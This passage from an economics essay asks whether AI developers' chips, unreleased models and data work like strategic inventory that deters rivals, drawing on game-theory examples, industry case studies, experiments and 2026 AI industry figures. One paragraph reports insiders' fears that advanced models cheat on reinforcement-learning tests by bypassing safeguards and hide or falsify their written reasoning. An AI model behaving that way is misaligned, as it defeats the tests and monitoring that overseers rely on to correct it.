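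Former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had made a similar demand in September, after earlier, temporary changes of pace. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." Anthropic's new delay came with a date, which made it more predictable, but its rivals still had to take the company's word for how it was using its chips in the meantime.

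## Whether model weights and data behave like a stock

Rivals can learn something about a developer's chips from permits and contracts, but much less about its unreleased models. Even a rival that knew exactly which models a developer held could not count them like goods in a warehouse. The inventory argument depends on how many units the holder will want to sell, and a set of weights does not correspond to any particular number of units.

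### A model is not a quantity

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, treat a trained model as a distinct kind of capital. Using it doesn't wear it out, and only computing power limits how many requests it can answer. In their economic model, each extra request costs more to serve as a cluster fills up, and that cost grows without bound as demand approaches the chips' capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

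Model weights give firm A the option to bring a better product to market sooner than a rival that hasn't yet trained one. They don't commit A to selling any particular quantity, whereas the 9 units in its store do.

Suppose customers would pay 9 more per unit for A's unreleased model than for the models already on sale. Before the release, A and B each earn 36. If A releases the model and has enough compute to serve 12 units, it sells 12 and earns 144, while B sells 3 and earns 9. If A has enough compute for only 6 units, it sells 6 at the higher price and earns 90, while B still sells 6 and earns 36. The better model makes it profitable for A to sell more, but A can do so only if it has the compute. In Zhang and Zhang's model, a better product also draws customers away from rivals directly, but a firm still can't serve more customers than its chips allow.

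### When a held model deters a rival

Suppose A has enough compute, and B must again pay 25 to enter the market. Releasing the model also has a drawback for A, such as the price of safety testing or the risk of an accident. If B stays out, releasing the model raises A's profit from 81 to 182.25, a gain of 101.25. If B enters, releasing the model raises A's profit from 36 to 144, a gain of 108.

| Cost to A of releasing | If B stays out | If B enters | B's decision |
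|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 101.25 | A releases | A releases | Stays out |
| Between 101.25 and 108 | A holds the model back | A releases | Stays out if it knows about the model |
| More than 108 | A holds the model back | A holds the model back | Enters |

A uses the model as a reserve only in the middle row. In the first row, A would release the model anyway, so B stays out because the model is on sale. In the last row, B can enter safely because A would lose by carrying out its threat.

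The middle range exists because a developer without rivals already earns a good profit from its old model, and the new one would replace some of those sales. Once B has entered, A has less of that profit to lose. But the range is narrow, and it disappears if the new model is only slightly better. If customers would pay 3 more per unit instead of 9, releasing it would be worth 29.25 to A without a rival and 28 with one, so no release cost would make A wait for B to enter.

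### What developers were holding back in late 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Rivals had seen evidence of this. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

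So rivals knew the models existed, but they had less reason to expect the companies to release them. Many employees no longer believed this could be done safely. One reason was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safeguards. Another was that safety researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning, which the most advanced models sometimes hid or replaced with a misleading version. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

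The companies' statements also support this. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. According to Amodei, Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If these models are that hard to release safely, they belong in the last row of the table, and a competitor has little to fear from them until the developers solve the safety problems.

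When a leading developer withholds a much better model and cites safety, safety is a more plausible explanation than a strategic reserve, although a developer building a reserve could use the same excuse. The leading developers had strong reasons to release whatever they could. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. In those conditions, a developer that withholds a much better model gives up a chance to move well ahead of its rivals.

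Employees and researchers were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use permanently. Mills describes a compromise in which companies would sell products built on such a model, for business or scientific work, for example, but not offer the model itself. That would make the threat to competitors more credible, because the developer could enter their markets without releasing the model generally.

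### OpenAI's response to DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) reported OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's response on January 27. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* quotes the rest of his post, including "We will pull up some releases." According to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*, this meant that OpenAI would release some products sooner than planned.

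Altman's post makes OpenAI sound like a company drawing on a reserve, and BGR guessed that he meant o3, a stronger model. The dates only weakly support this reading. Epoch AI records that OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024 and released a smaller version, o3-mini, on January 31, four days after the post. But OpenAI had said in December that it was aiming for the end of January, so o3-mini may have arrived on schedule. The full o3 didn't come out until April 16, eleven weeks after the post.

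The reserve also failed to deter DeepSeek, which released R1 a month after OpenAI showed o3 publicly. DeepSeek could expect OpenAI to release o3 whatever DeepSeek did, as in the first row of the table. Holding a more capable model in reserve also does little to deter a competitor whose main advantage is price, and an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

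### How quickly a lead ages

Like the finished goods in the inventory models, a trained model doesn't deteriorate, but rivals need less and less compute to match it as training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to score 179 models on a single scale. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one set of methods, to measure how much the score rises with extra compute. They treated any improvement at the frontier that extra compute couldn't explain as progress in methods.

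The central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, but estimates across the three families ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

| Time since the developer trained the model | Compute a rival needs, central estimate | Slowest estimate | Fastest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 64% | 100% | 38% |
| 6 months | 41% | 100% | 14% |
| 12 months | 17% | 100% | 2% |

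The highest figures came from the Llama 3.1 family, which Ho and colleagues trusted less than the others. More recently, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, although he thought compute was perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

At the central rate, holding a trained AI model is expensive compared with holding stock in the inventory models. In the running example, a firm could afford to pay at most 4.3% extra to have its stock ready early. The compute needed to train a given model falls by that much in about nine days. The comparison is loose, because training is a one-off cost while the 4.3% applies to every unit. Still, it suggests that a developer would need a much better reason than market leadership to train a model months before it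 wanted to sell it.

A rival can catch up with a model held in reserve without buying more chips. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, the frontier rose by 0.55 points a year, while better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year for a developer with constant compute. A model half a year ahead of the frontier would lead it by about 0.28 points. A rival that kept pace with the frontier would reach that level in six months, and one that added no compute would take about eleven months.

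*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why more efficient training need not end a large developer's lead. More developers can afford a given level of capability (the access effect), but every developer can also get more from its existing budget (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders still reach new capabilities first. However, a developer benefits from the performance effect only if it trains again. A model it already has stays as capable as it was, while the access effect brings more rivals up to that level.

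How much of the lead remains also depends on what customers need. If improving a model no longer makes it more useful for some task, rivals catch up on that task and the leader's extra capability adds little. If customers only care which model is best, as in algorithmic trading, even a small lead can be very valuable. Pilz and colleagues add that the gap could narrow if leading developers put safety ahead of capability. If a leader shelves a model it finds uncontrollable, others could still eventually train a similar one.

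Zhang and Zhang try to put a rate on the loss of value. In their model, what a developer gains from its capability depends on how it compares with its competitors, so a model loses value when others improve. For a developer level with the leader, the annual rate of loss is

δ₀ + [1 + θ(1 − 1/*N*)] × *g*,

where δ₀ covers ordinary wear and maintenance, *N* is the number of developers, *g* is the frontier's growth rate, and θ measures how strongly customers prefer the more capable model. With four developers and θ set at 2 for illustration, frontier growth of 20% a year would make the model lose value at a rate of 50% a year before any wear. A developer that has fallen behind loses value faster still. A model on sale at least earns something while this happens, whereas an unreleased one brings in no revenue.

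The formula is less reliable for a dominant developer. Zhang and Zhang measure value by how much the developer would gain from slightly more capability. They prove that a rival's progress lowers this gain, but only for a developer with less than half of the market. In their equations, the gain is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the developer's market share. If a rival's improvement cuts that share from 70% to 60%, *s*(1 − *s*) rises from 0.21 to 0.24. The developer's profit is lower, but it has more reason to improve its model, like the leader in the earlier contest whose best response to a laggard's effort was to increase its own.

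### Distillation and theft

A rival can also catch up through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

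In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said that it significantly shortened their development timelines. They said that Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, had drawn on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic and the US government both have an interest in presenting Chinese progress as copying, and neither document measures how many months distillation saved.

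Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so rivals can't use it on a model that its owner has kept entirely to itself. This gives a developer a reason to hold back its best model that has no equivalent for ordinary goods, since selling goods from a stockpile doesn't help rivals make them. Releasing the model brings in revenue, but competitors can potentially train on every answer the developer sells, so the developer starts to lose its lead faster.

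A thief can copy a model's weights whether or not the model has been released. The owner keeps its own copy and loses only its lead. Concern about such theft was one reason Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks. A thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model.

### How far behind the followers are

The best measure of how long a lead lasts is the gap between proprietary models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) took each open model's score and counted the days since a public proprietary model first reached it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the gap in cybersecurity, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured it by how long a task a model can complete. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones,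 whose questions developers can't see in advance.

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
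| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate how capable open models are. That may help explain why Amodei, as quoted by StanislavKrym, put the American lead over Chinese models at up to 6–12 months, when a Chinese model was only 93 days behind on Raschka's measure. The difference may also arise because Raschka counted only released models. If a developer finished a model three months before releasing it, and an open model matched it three months after the release, the lead lasted six months, but Raschka's measure would show three.

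Followers can take business from a leader without matching its best model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the open models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Holding a better model in reserve offers little protection in this part of the market, because customers already have models that are good enough.

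### Using a held model for research

A lead ages this way only if its holder makes no further progress. The holder could use its unreleased model to speed up its own research enough to widen the lead. Suppose A is three months ahead and makes as much progress each month as its rivals make in two. After a year, its lead will have grown to fifteen months. In the contest for a prize, a developer whose effort counted twice as much as its rival's could make the rival drop out by committing first.

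The main evidence for such a speed-up is METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and competitors also use AI in their research, so they may have sped up too. If Anthropic had been improving its models twice as fast as everyone else, its public models should have been getting further ahead, yet the leading developers' public models were nearly equal in October. Comparing public models would not reveal an advantage in unreleased ones.

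Because weights are easy to copy, a company can sell access to a model while using it for its own research. Research use alone therefore doesn't explain why a developer would keep a model off the market. Holding it back helps the company's research only if customers would take up chips that its researchers need, or if rivals would use the model to speed up their own work. Methods may be a more durable advantage than models, since competitors can't easily work them out from a model's answers. The evidence that Anthropic asked METR to leave out may have included such methods.

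Developers may also limit this use themselves. Kaplan wrote that they must avoid letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. According to Amodei, Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. If the compute needed to match the model falls sixfold a year, it falls by about 7% in 14 days, so the company loses only a small part of its lead by waiting.

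### Data

Data is like weights in that a seller can license a data set to one developer and still have it to sell to the next. But the owner can also refuse later buyers, or promise one buyer that it will. An exclusive licence would then leave rivals short just as overbuying would, whatever they believe about the holder's plans.

Being shut out of data could set a developer back because compute can't easily replace it. Zhang and Zhang give a formula for how data and compute combine to produce capability. If the two have equal weight in the formula, a developer that lost half of its data would need about 2.2 times as much compute to keep up. A developer that lost more than about 97% could not keep up, however much compute it had.

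Exclusivity is nevertheless hard to buy. Suppose a data set would reduce a firm's unit cost from 12 to 9. If both firms license it, each earns 49. If only A has it, A earns 64 and B earns 25. A would pay up to 15 more to have the data to itself, but B would pay up to 24 to get it too, so the owner does better by selling to both. In the running example, this holds for any saving smaller than the full unit cost of 12.

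The social network Reddit has sold access to its users' posts to more than one developer. It announced an agreement with Google in February 2024, reportedly worth about $60 million a year, and another with OpenAI that May. It also restricted access for those who hadn't paid, and in June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had collected Reddit users' posts without a licence. The same month, the social network X, which belongs to the same group as xAI, changed its terms to forbid developers from using its posts to train AI models. A data owner that competes with AI developers has more reason than Reddit to refuse to sell to them.

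Many other websites have closed to new collectors without selling to anyone. Longpre and colleagues' *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined the sources of C4, a widely used collection of web text. Within a year, new instructions to automated collectors had fully restricted at least 5% of its text, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. These instructions work only if collectors choose to obey them. A developer that had already copied the pages kept its copy, so it gained an advantage over later entrants without buying anything.

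Fan and colleagues measured the effect of these closures in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) by training language models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without the websites that had opted out. Leaving those sites out made almost no difference to general knowledge, but excluding major publishers reduced performance in biomedicine. Leading models are far larger and may depend more on rare sources. Old copies of a site also become outdated, because they contain nothing written after it closed.

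The data a developer gathers from its own users may be the hardest for rivals to copy. Zhang and Zhang describe a cycle in which a better model attracts more use, and feedback from that use improves the model. If developers learn from this data faster than it goes out of date, a small lead can grow until one firm dominates the market. A developer can't start that cycle with a model it keeps in reserve, while a competitor selling a weaker model can collect feedback from its users.

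## How rivals have responded in markets, experiments and the AI industry

Firms in other industries have tried to pre-empt competitors by building capacity, so there is some record of whether rivals retreat, run short or build more. The record is hard to interpret because a newcomer scared off by a large plant never appears in the data, and the market looks like one that nobody wanted to enter. The most informative studies come from industries where the threat of entry was documented, for example in a competitor's announced plans or in company files that came out in a legal case.

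### DuPont's plan for titanium dioxide

In the 1970s, the chemical company DuPont tried to capture most of the growth in the American market for titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, paper and plastic. The economist Pankaj Ghemawat analysed the case in 1984, and the lecture slides *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry* give the figures. DuPont had a process that could use cheap, low-grade ore. In 1970 and 1971, the price of high-grade ore rose 70% and stricter pollution rules hit the oldest production process. By 1972, DuPont's costs were about 17% below those of firms using the oldest process.

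DuPont decided in May 1972 to build enough capacity to raise its market share from 30% in 1970 to 65% in 1985. A new plant at DeLisle, Mississippi, would add 200,000 tons to the industry's capacity of about 770,000 tons. By 1975 the plan was in trouble because demand had grown more slowly than DuPont expected, competitors had kept their polluting plants open, and the company's cash flow had deteriorated.

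An internal team then compared a modest plan with two versions of a growth strategy. If DuPont aimed for 43% of the market, the team expected rivals to add 160,000 tons of capacity between 1975 and 1981. If it aimed for about 55%, the team expected them to add 110,000 or 50,000 tons, depending on the version. Growth would push prices down at first, but with fewer rival plants, prices would end up about 3% higher. The team valued the cash flow from the growth strategy at $53 million or $73 million over ten years, compared with $14 million for the modest plan.

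DuPont's low costs might have justified growth even if rivals had ignored it. Ghemawat tested this by removing the expected price rise from the calculation. Growth then beat the modest plan only if DuPont discounted future profits at less than 13.2% a year, compared with 19.6% when the price rise was included. According to the slides, DuPont's rate almost certainly lay between the two, so it chose growth only because it expected to hold rivals back. For that to be true, DuPont must have wanted a return from a risky plant at least 4.4 points above the 7.3–8.8% that top-rated corporate bonds yielded at the time. This is plausible, but a company content with 12% would have built the plant for its low costs alone.

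DuPont's figures are also forecasts. They show how far a large firm expected its rivals to retreat, but not whether the rivals did. The US Federal Trade Commission later considered whether the expansion was an illegal attempt to monopolize the market, and dismissed the complaint. The opinion in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1980) describes the growth plan as consistent with projected demand, but accepts that such large plants inevitably tend to restrict competitors' expansion. The complaint had also accused DuPont of exaggerating its expansion plans and announcing them too early. An AI developer that publicizes a letter of intent as if it were a purchase could face the same accusation.

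### Chemical plants

Gilbert and Lieberman (1987), in *Investment and Coordination in Oligopolistic Industries*, examined investment in 24 chemical products. When one firm invested, its rivals temporarily became less likely to expand. Large firms tended to keep their market shares, while smaller firms tended to invest at the same time as their rivals. A firm that moved first reduced the risk that a rival would build an unnecessary plant alongside its own, but it did not gain market share permanently.

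Pre-emption of this kind resembles taking turns. Suppose demand grows enough to fill one new plant every two years. The firm that commits first fills the current gap, and its rival waits for the next one. Neither firm ends up permanently larger, and the industry avoids some excess capacity. An AI developer whose order persuades a competitor to postpone a data centre by a year may likewise have gained only a temporary lead.

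Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, examined 38 chemical products using statistical models of investment decisions and individual cases. He found that established firms rarely held excess capacity to keep newcomers out, and that they invested in much the same way as newcomers did.

The response also depended on who was expanding. In *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1987), a study of 39 products, established firms in concentrated industries built faster after a newcomer arrived, but cut back to make room when another established firm expanded. This difference did not appear in less concentrated industries. The first and third views therefore both describe what happened in the same industries. If AI developers behave like chemical companies, a new competitor with a large stock of chips should prompt the leaders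 to build, whereas a large order by one leader should make the others somewhat more cautious.

Economists disagree about how common deterrence is. In *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity*, Robles (2000) lists three studies from the 1990s that found firms using idle capacity to prevent entry, and two from the 1980s that found otherwise. One of those two is Ghemawat's study of DuPont, which the lecture slides treat as a case of pre-emption. Both readings can be right if DuPont meant to hold rivals back with capacity it would eventually use.

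Idle capacity is especially weak evidence of a firm's motive when the market is growing. In Robles's model, a newcomer will accept early losses to gain a foothold that becomes profitable once demand has grown. To keep it out, the established firm needs enough capacity to make the later period unprofitable for the newcomer too, which can be more than the firm can use now. The model assumes demand grows fast enough that, in the running example, the highest price any customer would pay rises from 30 to more than 57 between the two periods. A firm expecting that much growth would also have a reason to build early that has nothing to do with keeping rivals out.

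### Casinos and drive-in cinemas

Casinos offer a better test, because companies announce plans to enter a local market and some of the plans fail. *Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence* used US data on such plans and found that casinos threatened by a nearby plan expanded their buildings by 2,300 square feet on average. An expansion of that size was associated with a 6.8-percentage-point higher chance that the plan would fail. Casinos expanded when entry was uncertain but not when it was assured, as one would expect if they were trying to prevent it. A casino preparing for tougher competition would have had reason to expand in both cases.

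The effect is modest, and deterrence worked best on newcomers that already faced other serious obstacles. Debt also limited firms' ability to respond. Cookson (2017), in *Leverage and strategic preemption*, found that casinos with little debt expanded by 30% when threatened, while heavily indebted casinos facing the same threat did not expand. A laggard in AI may therefore fail to respond to a rival's purchase because it cannot borrow, even if building would be its best response.

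Researchers can also detect pre-emption by looking where theory predicts it should be strongest. Compass Lexecon's *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* (2026) summarises a study of American drive-in cinemas from 1945 to 1957, which found that pre-emptive entry was most likely in middle-sized markets. This matches Dixit's three cases, since a very small town would not attract a second cinema anyway, and nothing could keep one out of a large city. The market for the most capable AI models may be in this middle range because training them costs so much, but the market for cheaper AI services has room for many sellers.

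### Evidence on inventories

All of this evidence concerns capacity or early entry. There is very little direct evidence that a stock of finished goods makes rivals sell less, even though the argument began with inventory models. The best-known field study of strategic inventories, Rotemberg and Saloner's *The Cyclical Behavior of Strategic Inventories* (1989), concerns the opposite use, in which stocks help firms avoid competing. In it, two firms tacitly keep prices high, and each holds stock to be able to punish the other for cheating.

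The running example shows why this could work. Suppose each firm has 10 units in stock. If their understanding breaks down, each will want to sell all 10, because it has already paid to produce them. The price falls to 10, and each firm loses 20 on goods that cost 12 apiece. Without stock, each would still earn the Cournot profit of 36 after a breakdown. The firms therefore have more reason to fear a price war when both hold large stocks.

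In this model, firms may need larger stocks when demand is high, because cheating is more tempting then. Rotemberg and Saloner found, as they had predicted, that the link between inventories and sales was stronger in concentrated industries. They also described several cartels in which inventories played a part. Their results suggest that stocks can influence competitors, but do not show a firm using its stock to gain market share. If AI developers' reserves worked this way, they would discourage rivals from starting a price war, without any developer needing to retreat.

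### Followers who punish leaders

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden motives, because the experimenter sets the costs and sees every decision. Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, used the running example's demand with a unit cost of 6 instead of 12. The lower cost raises every predicted quantity by a third, so a Stackelberg leader should sell 12 units and a follower 6. In a companion experiment, where the researchers decided in advance who would lead, leaders sold 10.19 units on average and followers sold 8.32.

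On the scale of the running example, the leader, A, sold an average of about 7.6 units and the follower, B, about 6.2. At those quantities A would earn about 31.5, less than the 36 it would get if neither firm led. Followers chose their best response when the leader held back, but when the leader sold more than 7 units they typically sold at least one unit too many. Leaders would have earned much more by selling less.

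In the main experiment, 70 Berlin students chose whether to commit early or wait. Players who committed did not know whether their opponent was also committing, while players who waited saw any commitment before replying. Opponents changed at random every round. Thirty students could choose any whole number from 3 to 15, and the other forty could choose only 6, 8 or 12. Theory predicted that one player would commit to 12 and the other would wait and reply with 6. This happened in 24 of 445 cases with the full range (5.4%) and in 10 of 200 cases with three options (5%).

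| Choice in the first period (long list) | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| 6 | 55.0 |
| 8 (Cournot) | 59.4 |
| 10 | 52.2 |
| 12 (Stackelberg leader) | 32.5 |
| Wait | 53.5 |

A leader who sold 12 should have earned 72, but some leaders faced another player who had also committed, and many met a follower who refused to give way. With the short list, 27 leaders chose 12 against a player who had waited. Ten followers replied with 6, fourteen with 8 and three with 12. A follower who chose 8 instead of 6 gave up 4 of its 36 points and reduced the leader's earnings by 24.

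In the opening example, B kept selling 6 units only because it thought A was bluffing. The students could see that the leader was committed and still refused to cut back, which cost them only 11% of their profit.

Experience made followers less willing to give way. In the first 15 rounds with the long list, they sold 0.15 units less for each extra unit the leader sold, while theory predicts half a unit less. In the last 15 rounds, they sold 0.44 units more for each extra unit, treating quantities as strategic complements. This rise came from two of the three sessions. In the third, followers began close to their best response and then mostly sold the same amount whatever the leader did.

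Huck and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal results. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, explain it without assuming spite. In their model, some players choose almost at random, and others think one step ahead and wait so they can respond to the random players. A player who thinks two steps ahead would like to lead against someone who waits, but might be facing a random player who has also committed, and so commits to more than the Cournot quantity but less than the full Stackelberg one, as many students did. This model fits the data better than a noisy version of the standard theory. It also explains why players often waited, which a dislike of inequality does not.

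### Unequal costs and competition on price

Two identical firms have no obvious way to agree on who leads, so a difference in costs might help. According to *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (2019), Fonseca, Huck and Normann tested this in 2005 by giving one firm lower costs. Most players committed in the first period, but they still chose the Cournot quantities most often. Wieland Müller's 2006 test of Saloner's game with two production periods, the experiment closest to the inventory models, also found little support for the theory.

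In the 2019 experiment, firms chose prices, as AI developers do. Its 144 participants had more reason to accept a leader, because when firms compete on price, both earn more if one moves first. With random opponents, the low-cost firm led in 23% of rounds and both firms waited in 61%. With the same opponent throughout, the low-cost firm led in 44% and both waited in 43%. Leadership therefore emerges more readily when it benefits both sides and the players face each other repeatedly. But the leader in that game charges a high price that its rival can follow, whereas a developer with a stockpile wants its rival to expect low prices.

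### A market with room for one

Commitment worked much better in an experiment on entry. In *Forward induction and the excess capacity puzzle* (Brandts, Cabrales and Charness, 2003), 108 participants in Barcelona competed for a market that could support only one firm. If both firms entered, price competition wiped out their revenue and each lost the cost of its plant. In one version, the established firm could pay half that cost in advance, and the newcomer would see the payment.

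| | Rounds | Established firm got the market | Newcomer entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid half in advance | 189 | 86% | 11% |
| Did not pay in advance | 261 | 56% | 30% |

Entry was almost two thirds lower when the payment was visible. These newcomers had more to lose by resisting than the Berlin followers did, which probably explains why the newcomers gave way and the followers didn't. A newcomer that stayed out kept 80 points, while one that entered against a determined rival ended with nothing. In the quantity experiment, a follower could resist and still keep 32 of its 36 points. A stockpile should therefore deter a competitor that would lose its whole investment more reliably than one that would only get a smaller share.

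The established firm usually won even without paying in advance. Players seem to have thought that whoever was there first had a claim to the market. In another version of the game, both firms could pay in advance. Bagwell and Ramey's argument that a newcomer can capture a market with a large investment implies that the newcomer should then have won every round. It won 15% of rounds, and the established firm won 45%. An early leader in AI might likewise discourage some newcomers by reputation alone, regardless of how many chips it has.

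### What students can show about large firms

Firms are more likely than students to choose their best response, because they have more money at stake and can draw on forecasting teams and paid advice. A follower in the Berlin experiment who punished a leader gave up about 22 cents, and only if the computer picked that round for payment. Managers of a large company who built data centres out of resentment could cost it billions of dollars and would have to explain the loss to shareholders.

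Other differences give AI companies more reason than the students had to resist a rival's expansion. The students met a new opponent each round, so punishing a greedy leader brought them no later benefit. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another year after year. If one of them shows that it will not shrink when a competitor expands, the competitor may expand less next time. Punishment can then raise later profits by building a reputation, so a firm can look as stubborn as the students for purely commercial reasons. A company that cares about its size will also cut back less than one that cares only about profit, as in the model with managers paid for revenue.

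The experiments are most useful for testing whether the theory works under ideal conditions. Players knew the exact payoffs and could see the leader's quantity, yet followers in the quantity market often refused to cut back. In the noisy-signal experiment, where followers had only two replies to choose from, they mostly gave way, so the result depends on the game. But the students could always afford to produce and could never be left without an input, so these experiments don't test the second view.

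### Two years of AI announcements

AI developers have announced enough large investments for us to see how their rivals behaved afterwards. The rivals kept building in most cases, but in every case something other than the investment could also explain their behaviour.

| Date | Move | What rivals did next | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI and partners announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years | Meta, Alphabet and Amazon announce larger budgets within about two weeks | Companies usually present yearly budgets at that time |
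| Early 2025 | Microsoft gives up planned data-centre space | Google and Meta take over some of it | Both already needed more space |
| September–October 2025 | OpenAI signs a letter of intent for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and a deal for 6 gigawatts of AMD chips | Anthropic secures access to up to a million Google chips | Anthropic's own sales were growing fast |
| May 2026 | SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic | Google also rents from SpaceX | A shortage had made renting out chips very profitable |

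The first row looks most like escalation, but it doesn't establish that rivals were responding to Stargate. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a budget of $60–65 billion three days after Stargate, followed by Alphabet with $75 billion and Amazon with about $100 billion. A company can't redesign a budget that large in three days, and Microsoft had announced its plan to spend $80 billion on January 3, before Stargate. The order of the announcements mostly reflects the calendar. To show a response, one would need to know what Meta had planned to spend before it heard about Stargate.

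The investment bank TD Cowen reported in March 2025 that Microsoft had dropped about two gigawatts of planned capacity in the United States and Europe, and linked this to a decision not to support more of OpenAI's training. Google and Meta took some of the space, which fits the first view, that rivals do more when a competitor does less. It fits the second view equally well, since firms that had been short of space would also take whatever became free. The retreat was brief in any case, and Microsoft's spending plans for 2026 are among the largest in the industry.

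xAI came closest to giving up ground when it merged into SpaceX, which rented much of its capacity to two competitors. That would fit the patent-race models, in which a laggard slows down when the leaders pull away. However, SpaceX kept developing its own models, and the rent alone would explain the decision. The merger and the leases also left the total amount of computing power unchanged and put more of it at the leaders' disposal.

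Some developers that couldn't get compute from one supplier found another source. Anthropic, for example, went to SpaceX after Meta refused to supply it. Chinese developers have faced a much more serious shortage, because US export controls restrict their access to the best chips. These controls come closer to a test of the second view than any private purchase does, because the US government imposed them for its own reasons and not in response to a surge in demand.

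*Behind the Billions*, by Kuehn and Chawla, reports that Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and that ByteDance reportedly plans capital spending of $23 billion in 2026, about a tenth of Amazon's figure. Beijing is reportedly preparing to spend $295 billion on data centres over five years, and expects to rely increasingly on Chinese chips. The shortage has therefore led China to build its own supply. Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the American leaders in 2026, so the shortage held back China's computing power far more than its models. Differences in revenue and access to finance may also explain part of the gap in spending.

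### Why higher spending doesn't settle the question

The four largest American spenders have all raised their capital budgets steeply. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put their combined capital spending in 2025 at about $410 billion. The companies' plans for 2026, as reported by Kuehn and Chawla, add up to $720–745 billion, an increase of 76–82%. These totals cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, but much of the money goes to AI and cloud computing.

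This can be consistent with the view that rivals retreat, because a rival can retreat and still grow if demand is rising. Suppose the highest price customers would pay in the running example increases from 30 to 36 or 42.

| Highest price customers would pay | Each firm sells if both choose at once | A sells if it leads | B sells if A leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 36 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
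| 42 | 10 | 15 | 7.5 |

Suppose the two firms start at 6 units each, demand then rises to the level in the last row, and A commits first. B's sales grow from 6 units to 7.5, but they would have reached 10 if A had not committed. An outsider who saw only the growth might conclude that A's stock had no effect on B. B's retreat shows up only in its market share, which falls from a half to a third.

The companies' revisions to their plans during 2026 give little sign that a leader made the others scale back. Microsoft is not in the table below because its financial year ends in June.

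| Company | Plan for 2026 as of January–February | Later plan | Change at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $200 billion | $220 billion | 10% |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | 11% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | 10% |

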